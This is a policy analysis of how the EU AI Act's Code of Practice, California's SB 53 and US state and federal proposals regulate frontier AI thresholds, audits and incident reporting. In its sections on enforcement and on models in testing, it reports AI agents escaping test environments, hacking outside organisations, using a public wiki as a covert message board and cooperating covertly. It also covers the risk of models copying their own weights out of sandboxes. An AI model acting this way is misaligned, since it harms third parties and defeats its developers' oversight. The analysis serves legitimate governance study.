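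For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, gathers outside information, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Companies can therefore meet the duty for biological weapons, where there are no data to support a precise figure. But a poor estimate is harder to challenge when it is given in words, because two experts can mean very different things by "unlikely".

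### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires capability thresholds, under the name "systemic risk tiers". For each of the four named risks, the company must define tiers based on what a model can do. It may add other factors, such as how a model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.

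The Code requires companies to define a tier their models have not yet reached. Otherwise, a later model could become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, for example, the company would need to add a cyber tier above Critical, unless its separate European documents already contained one.

The company also has to leave a safety margin that accounts for flawed tests, improvements in the model after testing, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets its unacceptable tier at taking over a defended network in half of attempts, and a new model succeeds in four out of ten. A 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, and a larger token budget might raise the rate further. A company that applied the margin seriously would treat the model as having reached the tier.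 But the Code sets no minimum size for the margin, so a less careful company could decide that the model hasn't reached the tier and call its own margin appropriate.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company has to act before proceeding. It can hold the model back, limit who may use it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment.

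Measure 4.2 requires in substance what companies promised at Seoul, but a regulator now oversees compliance. It has no exception for a close race with a careless competitor, so it is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which does not commit the company to delay in such a race. A company might try to get the effect of an exception by treating competitors' models as part of the background when it defines acceptable risk. The measure does not expressly prohibit this, but the company would have to justify it to the AI Office.

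The Code leaves companies fairly free to choose their safeguards, but these must be robust against attempts to defeat them. Its examples include filters, training a model to refuse certain requests and giving access only to vetted users. A company that keeps a model behind its own interface will need different protections from one that publishes the weights.

### Securing the weights

Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access. A company must state which attackers its security should stop, including outsiders and insiders. The Code describes the outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These attackers already have extensive hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.

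This closely matches the attacker at the third of RAND's five security levels, one below the level Anthropic recommends to the industry for more advanced abilities. The Code's requirement is a minimum, and companies must consider their models' current and expected capabilities when setting their security goal. But the Code does not expressly require protection against states.

The detailed measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff and limits on who can access the weights directly. A company can use an alternative if it achieves the same purpose. The Code also treats an AI model as a possible insider threat, so companies must run models inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere.

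The security commitment includes a limited version of the marginal-risk clause. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption should rarely apply to a leading company's newest models, but it covers more models whenever someone publishes the weights of a more capable one.

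### What the AI Office receives

Before launch, the company writes a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It includes test results, the methods behind them, the safeguards and their known limitations, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show the regulator only flattering examples. The report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

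The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale. Only national security law can justify redactions, so the office may see evidence that a company would remove from a public version, such as the data on automated research that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

However, the office may see the evidence too late to influence the launch. A report can arrive on launch day and still be on time. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, it can also accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report contains the company's reasons for proceeding but not the detailed test results. The system therefore relies on the company to make the right decision before launch, with the Commission correcting mistakes afterwards.

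A company must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or a major improvement in the model. For its most capable models, it generally has to provide an update every six months. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Adding a tool or increasing the computing budget can be enough to move a model into a higher risk tier.

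### Outside evaluators

Companies must also involve independent evaluators in their model tests. Evaluators need technical skill, relevant expertise and secure working practices, and they must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. They should receive adequate access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. By comparison, UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI may have given other testers longer.

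A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the additional uncertainty. The second is when its model is "similarly safe or safer", meaning that it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant tests and has no other features likely to increase the risk materially. The reference can be a model that was already on the market when the Code came out, so companies don't have to repeat the full process for products well behind the frontier.

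The definition of independence will affect how much this requirement achieves. Few organisations have both the skills to test a frontier model and no ties to the company that built it. The AI Office held a workshop on this problem, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the qualifications and independence evaluators need. A strict standard could leave companies with nobody to appoint, and the exception would then apply, while a loose standard would let them choose evaluators who depend on their goodwill.

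### Responsibility and incidents

A company must also assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and checking that these arrangements work. It can meet the monitoring requirement by giving that role to an executive who does not also run research or products. This separation should make it easier for the executive to object to a launch, but the Code does not give them a veto.

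The Code of Practice was unclear enough about how to allocate responsibility for risk that the European Commission published a legal analysis with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The analysis finds that the measure assigning the four responsibilities most needs clarification, and it draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which the Code replaces with deadlines. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it has good reason to suspect a link.

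| Consequence of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to file before their lawyers have determined whether the law requires one.

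### Which requirements companies already met

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025, Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative) compares the safety and security measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, documents from at least five companies contained relevant passages. The study suggests that the drafters built largely on practices companies had already described.

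The study is good evidence that most of the ideas were familiar, but weak evidence that companies had little left to do, because a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles and the study does not assess whether any company would comply. It also covers a draft that changed before July. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promised further improvement in a final round.

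The final Code followed the companies' frameworks in using capability tiers and setting conditions for holding back a release, both of which were already common by METR's count. Its security measures also overlap with OpenAI's requirements for High models.

The Code goes further than most frameworks on harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework three months before the final Code required signatories to define tiers for it. The Code's rule on outside evaluators is also broader than Anthropic's current policy, which requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

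More significantly, companies now report to an authority with legal powers. Under the Act, the authority can formally demand more evidence if an argument in a Model Report is unconvincing, and it can fine a company for giving a misleading answer.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Companies make the first decision about what level of risk is unacceptable. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, a test score that prohibits release or a common definition of a dangerous biological capability. Under the Code, all three companies would have to do a cyber assessment of the hypothetical hacking model that they would classify differently under their own policies. But one company could still draw the line at a model that defeats many hardened systems, while another could draw it much lower.

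Several terms in the Code give the AI Office grounds to object. A company's tiers must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Its framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the practices that developers generally accept as best. On a strict reading, if one company finds a better way to define or measure a cyber tier, the others may have to match it. SaferAI found a gap between the best single framework and the combined best practices, which suggests that companies could have to make substantial changes.

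The AI Office is well placed to make such comparisons because it can read every signatory's unredacted framework and Model Reports. If four companies treated a cyber capability as unacceptable without strong safeguards and a fifth accepted it, the office could ask the fifth to explain the difference. The majority could still be wrong, because companies can copy one another's mistakes and all set a threshold too high.

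If the office remains unconvinced, it can use the following powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Use in a dispute about a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Obtain the test results and the reasons for a tier |
| 92 | Evaluate a model or have others evaluate it, and demand access | Check whether the model has reached the tier |
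| 93 | Order compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Override the company's decision to release |
| 101 | Impose fines | Punish a breach, a misleading answer or a refusal of access |

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It might earn more than that from selling a leading model for several months, so the power to remove the model from the market could be a stronger deterrent.

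Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission would usually hold a structured dialogue with the company, in which the company can offer commitments and the Commission can make them binding. This is probably the most direct way for a framework promise to become an enforceable duty. A company might offer to keep its models' strongest cyber abilities restricted to vetted users until an outside evaluator had tested its filters. Once the Commission made that commitment binding by formal decision, the company could no longer drop it by amending its policy.

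The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only after conducting an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and the company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. For a cyber tier, the Commission could run a simulated attack and show the result, but it has no equivalent test for biological weapons. A procedural failure would be much easier to prove, for example if a company had defined no tier for manipulation, had left out a safety margin, or had appointed no outside evaluators and not looked for any.

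### The first requests for information

The obligations on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes its enforcement powers as "significant". On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, these were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

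Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These topics closely follow the Code. A separate set of questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, after which the company risks a fine.

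Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that some developers of the "most advanced" models had, but not all, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reported in September that the requests had mainly gone to companies outside that dialogue. The Commission had not disclosed whether either company had received one.

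A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Drawing on the Euronews account, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

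The August requests probably did not go to the two companies, and the Commission probably turned to formal powers after dialogue failed to produce enough information. That would reconcile the accounts. But Euronews is the only source for the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it, and Virkkunen named no companies when she discussed the requests in Dublin on 14 October.

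### Incident reports and outside testing

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that the company had filed an incident report, according to Cornelißen. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. Because the report's date is not public, only the Commission and OpenAI can currently check whether the company reported "without undue delay".

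On 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model months earlier, before the Commission's powers took effect. The tests therefore look more like UK AISI's voluntary arrangements than a compulsory evaluation under Article 92. But ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so its results could inform a later decision about either company.

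The next day, Regnier warned that developers should "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and notes that a restriction might remove only certain versions or features from the European market. The Commission says that a panel of independent scientists that advises it held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

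The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026, while Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who drafted the chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain later called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

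Recruitment is part of the problem. The drafters pointed out that UK AISI, which had no regulation to enforce, had attracted leading researchers from AI companies by approaching them directly, paying them unusually well and hiring quickly. They feared that such researchers would go to London if the Commission followed its normal hiring procedures. A small unit can still be effective if it chooses its cases well, but it would struggle to examine several long Model Reports, repeat difficult tests and investigate incidents at the same time.

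The office can also use information from people outside it. When enforcement began, it opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and other channels for complaints and for businesses that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The drafters had specifically asked for the whistleblower channel. Employees are among the few people who can tell the office when a company doesn't follow its written process.

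### Does the Act cover models in testing?

Several AI security incidents over the summer exposed a weakness in the Commission's legal position, as legal experts questioned how far its powers extended in such cases. In July, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

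The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The lawyers in Constantin's article argue that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, a company's duties could depend on the launch date. Article 55 would cover an escape the day after launch but might not cover one the day before, even if it did the same damage.

Several arguments weigh against such a narrow reading. The exemption cannot cover a model that is already on sale just because its developer is also testing it. The Act requires companies to notify the Commission about some models during training, which would make little sense if it did not apply to them until launch. The Code, which both companies signed, covers a model's whole life, including development and the company's own use.

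None of these arguments settles every case. The Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Commission's powers beyond those in the Act. The exemption does not apply to "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase was written for planned trials and does not clearly cover an accidental escape. OpenAI's incident report does not resolve the question either, since a company can report as a precaution without accepting that the law required it.

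Companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them. If the exemption is broad, Europe's legal duties would begin only when a model is ready for customers. Until then, the capability thresholds that apply would depend on the company's own policy and its promises under the Code.

### Has any release changed?

The accounts of enforcement up to 2 December describe information requests, dialogue, an incident report and voluntary testing. They mention no fines, no orders under Article 93, and no case in which the Commission made a company delay, restrict or withdraw a model. In mid-November, about a month after Euronews reported the investigation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had rated Critical. There were no reports that the Commission tried to stop the launch.

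Anthropic's six-week delay came during the same period, but the company said it delayed because it needed stronger safeguards. The Commission's questions may have added to the pressure, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

The Act may also lead companies to hold a model or feature back from Europe to avoid a dispute, and they need not explain why. In September the Commission declined to discuss which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Comparing each model's launch dates and features in Europe and the United States would show whether European customers were getting less, but no one could attribute the difference to the Act unless companies disclosed their reasons.

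## How do American laws and federal agencies use the frameworks?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A company must explain how it sets its capability thresholds, but no official sets or approves them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. The federal government has no similar law. Its testing centre, CAISI, examines models under voluntary agreements. By late 2026, there were several proposals in Washington for the government to set some of the limits itself.

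### The veto that led to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, and to some models made by retraining others. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this "kill switch" among the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one.

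Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a good argument against relying on compute thresholds, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has one at the same level. Legislators dropped a provision from an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk.

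After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, based its advice on the principle "trust but verify". Under this principle, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they hold most of the technical knowledge, but gives officials and other outsiders ways to check what they say. The report favoured public disclosure, third-party testing and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Legislators had added compulsory outside evaluation in July but removed it before the final vote, so the law relies more on trust than on verification.

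CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Companies also lobbied for that result. While the states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency law for legislators to copy. CSIS doubts that any one text was the model for the rest, because the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in several of the negotiations. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and vice-chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already voluntarily accepted the basic obligation in SB 53, to publish a framework and follow it.

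### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. A covered developer counts as "large" if its gross revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All covered developers must report serious incidents, publish information about their models and protect whistleblowers, but only large ones need a safety framework. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model as capable as any on the market without setting any capability thresholds.

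The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. It includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the initial training run, so a company can't avoid the law by shifting compute to those later stages.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have crossed California's training-compute threshold. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, according to CSIS. About fifteen more fell between the EU's threshold and California's. Kodama and Chen also name Google and Anthropic among the developers that California and the EU regulate, though neither made any of the three models. Public estimates probably miss some of the largest models because companies seldom publish their training compute.

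The law applies to "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
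- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second category probably doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model to write malware but directs the attack personally. OpenAI's High cyber threshold is broader because it covers models that remove bottlenecks for human attackers.

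The definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form from another source, unless that source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind chatbots use). A company therefore can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. OpenAI's framework has a similar effect because it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021.

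### From framework to incident report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying catastrophic capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight.

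Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists independent assessments among the required contents. CSIS reads the final text as requiring companies to disclose whether they used outside audits, but not to use them. CSIS's reading fits the bill's history better.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid a company to weaken a threshold or require it to use its best-known policy as its legal framework. OpenAI published a separate document about its legal duties in May 2026.

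When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The leading companies' system cards already contained most of this material, so the main change is that publishing it is now compulsory. A company can be fined for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

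California's law covers companies' internal use of their AI models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to a model before it goes on the market.

California's narrower incident rules give a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

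But few events qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, whereas signatories to the EU's Code must report weight theft itself within five days. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would not meet the injury requirement. It might still qualify under the category for models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had been cooperating covertly before the attack. The company makes the first decision about whether this was the kind of deception the law describes, which is open to interpretation.

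### Why California does not choose the thresholds

Both California and the EU leave companies to write their own thresholds. They differ in what happens next.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must write | How it defines and assesses its thresholds | Measurable tiers for four named risks, including one its model has not reached |
| Test for going ahead | Whatever the company's framework says | The company must judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |
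| Who receives the evidence | The public gets the framework and summaries | The AI Office gets the full framework and Model Report |
| Power over a release | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In Europe, a regulator can object that a company's tiers are not "appropriate" even if the company has followed them fully. California requires companies to set thresholds and follow them, but the state has no comparable way to object that the thresholds are too lax. If two companies released equally dangerous hacking models with the same weak filters, and only one had promised stronger filters, only that company would have broken its framework.

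One advantage of this design is that California did not have to decide how much biological risk is acceptable, a question on which no expert body has produced a usable number. The state could also pass the law without creating a large regulator. The attorney general can compare a company's promise with its conduct, which is a more familiar legal task than judging a model.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue for a business that takes in $20 billion a year. A court could find several violations, and a company found to have misled the public about safety could lose customers and staff. But the fine alone would not deter a company that expected a large profit from launching a model a month early. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that only the attorney general can sue to recover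 the penalty.

### The first year

SB 53 punishes companies that break their promises, but the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to discover when they do. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. It quotes Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

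Whistleblowers therefore provide much of the oversight that auditors or inspectors would provide elsewhere. SB 53 protects California employees who assess or manage risk if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Kodama and Chen point out that the state's general employment law goes further, protecting any California employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute. A company that breaches its own framework violates SB 53, so an engineer who learns that a company skipped a promised test can go to the attorney general without having to show that the model was dangerous.

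In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It defends the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. A law that makes companies produce evidence lets the state learn what stricter rules should contain. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), written by two of the study's contributors, had made the same case a month after the law passed, presenting it as a blueprint for such measures.

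A year later, much of that evidence was still not public. The state can keep incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues say basic questions remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to increase the supply of competent evaluators, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

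The study's summary mentions no fine or lawsuit, although critics have alleged breaches of the law. Even if no penalties had been imposed, that would be weak evidence that companies were complying, because the state has no routine inspections that would reveal a breach. The study's contributors are well informed, but some have ties to the industry. One has since moved to Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the METR guide, has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

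### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and requires more detailed frameworks. A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework that meets the stricter standard, so New York's rules may also determine the contents of the frameworks that Californians read.

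Illinois made the more important change with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York both considered mandatory outside checks but removed them, New York after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". An auditor could ask for the test results behind a threshold decision and find a breach that no employee had reported. But a compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its own promises, so it would not show whether the company's thresholds were sensible unless Illinois told auditors to judge that too.

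### Federal testing by agreement

CAISI, the testing centre in the Department of Commerce, works much like UK AISI. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, and in 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its tests cover the models' capabilities and their consequences for national security. CAISI can't compel a company to provide a model or order it to delay a launch.

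The government briefly considered a stronger measure after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without help. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe". This would have reversed the burden of proof for the whole industry. The order President Trump issued in June instead created a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their models.

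CSIS argues that the administration becomes less opposed to regulation when a model crosses a capability threshold that voluntary frameworks had not anticipated. The episode partly supports that view, because a demonstration of one model's abilities made officials consider a policy they had rejected. However, they then chose the version that left the final decision with companies.

In August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but, as Hiscott and colleagues report, did not publish it. Secrecy may be justified, since a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But outsiders can't know whether the government sets stricter thresholds than the companies do or applies them equally to every developer.

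On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the name an accompanying executive order gave to AI across federal agencies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, so it may become an early version of regulation.

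### A duty of care in place of a promise

In September, senators were working on a different plan, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are meeting a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

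A developer complies with SB 53 if it follows its own framework, even a weak one. A duty of care would require reasonable precautions, so a developer could follow its framework exactly and still break the law. Other companies' frameworks would be evidence of what is reasonable, much as the AI Office can compare one signatory's tiers with another's. The weakness of such a standard is that nobody knows precisely what it requires until an official or a court has applied it.

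In a letter on 16 September, a coalition of campaign groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for compulsory independent audits. Three weeks later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for a federal law on frontier AI, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026).

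Anthropic also proposed a bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* objects that the bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and that it would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The harm thresholds are close to those in SB 53, but they matter more in a law that can block a release, because the bill could not be used to block a dangerous model that fell below them.

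### Federal hazard levels

An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go furthest in replacing company thresholds with public ones. The government's standards institute, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

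The proposal is modeled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories, which also inspired Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. But AI companies would not write their own scale under this plan, just as laboratories do not write the biosafety scale.

Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, as they already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check during development whether each model's safeguards matched its level. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. The plan does not specify whether examiners could stop a launch if they found a mismatch. Its toughest consequences are for military and intelligence uses, where companies could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs.

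Common levels would remove the main oddity of the present system, which is that one company can rate a model Critical while another places the same model below every threshold. Government laboratories also know things about weapons that AI companies don't, so they could better judge which kinds of advice would remove a real obstacle for an attacker.

The six-month deadline looks optimistic. The EU's experts took about nine months to write the Code of Practice, and they left the thresholds to companies. Agencies could probably set a first cyber threshold within six months, since tests on simulated networks already give repeatable results. For biology, they would have no accepted test, just as the companies have none. A public threshold there would move the judgement from companies to agencies without making it more certain.

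### Amodei's principles and the charge of capture

In the November essay that also announced Anthropic's own delay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

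The speed limit would replace a company's discretion with a fixed delay. It would also bind competitors, removing Anthropic's stated reason for not promising to stop alone. Somebody would still have to decide when a model was "much stronger" than the last. Anthropic and METR found it hard to measure the speed-up in the company's research, so a legal definition would probably need a simpler test.

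David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing a leading company of asking for rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Anthropic does stand to gain. Karpf (2026), discussing Amodei's earlier essay in September, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A mandatory wait could protect a leader's position, and a company that already employs auditors and embedded evaluators would find it cheaper to comply than one that doesn't. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the September proposal, but the largest developers would also be expected to agree if the rules favoured them.

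Other parts of the plan fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal statute should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. A speed limit on self-improving AI would mainly restrict the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, so it would do little to keep out small competitors.

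Sacks uses Anthropic's interest in the outcome to discredit the regulation, while Karpf sees that interest as a reason not to let the industry police itself. On that view, Congress could adopt some of Amodei's ideas without giving Anthropic a special role in setting the details.

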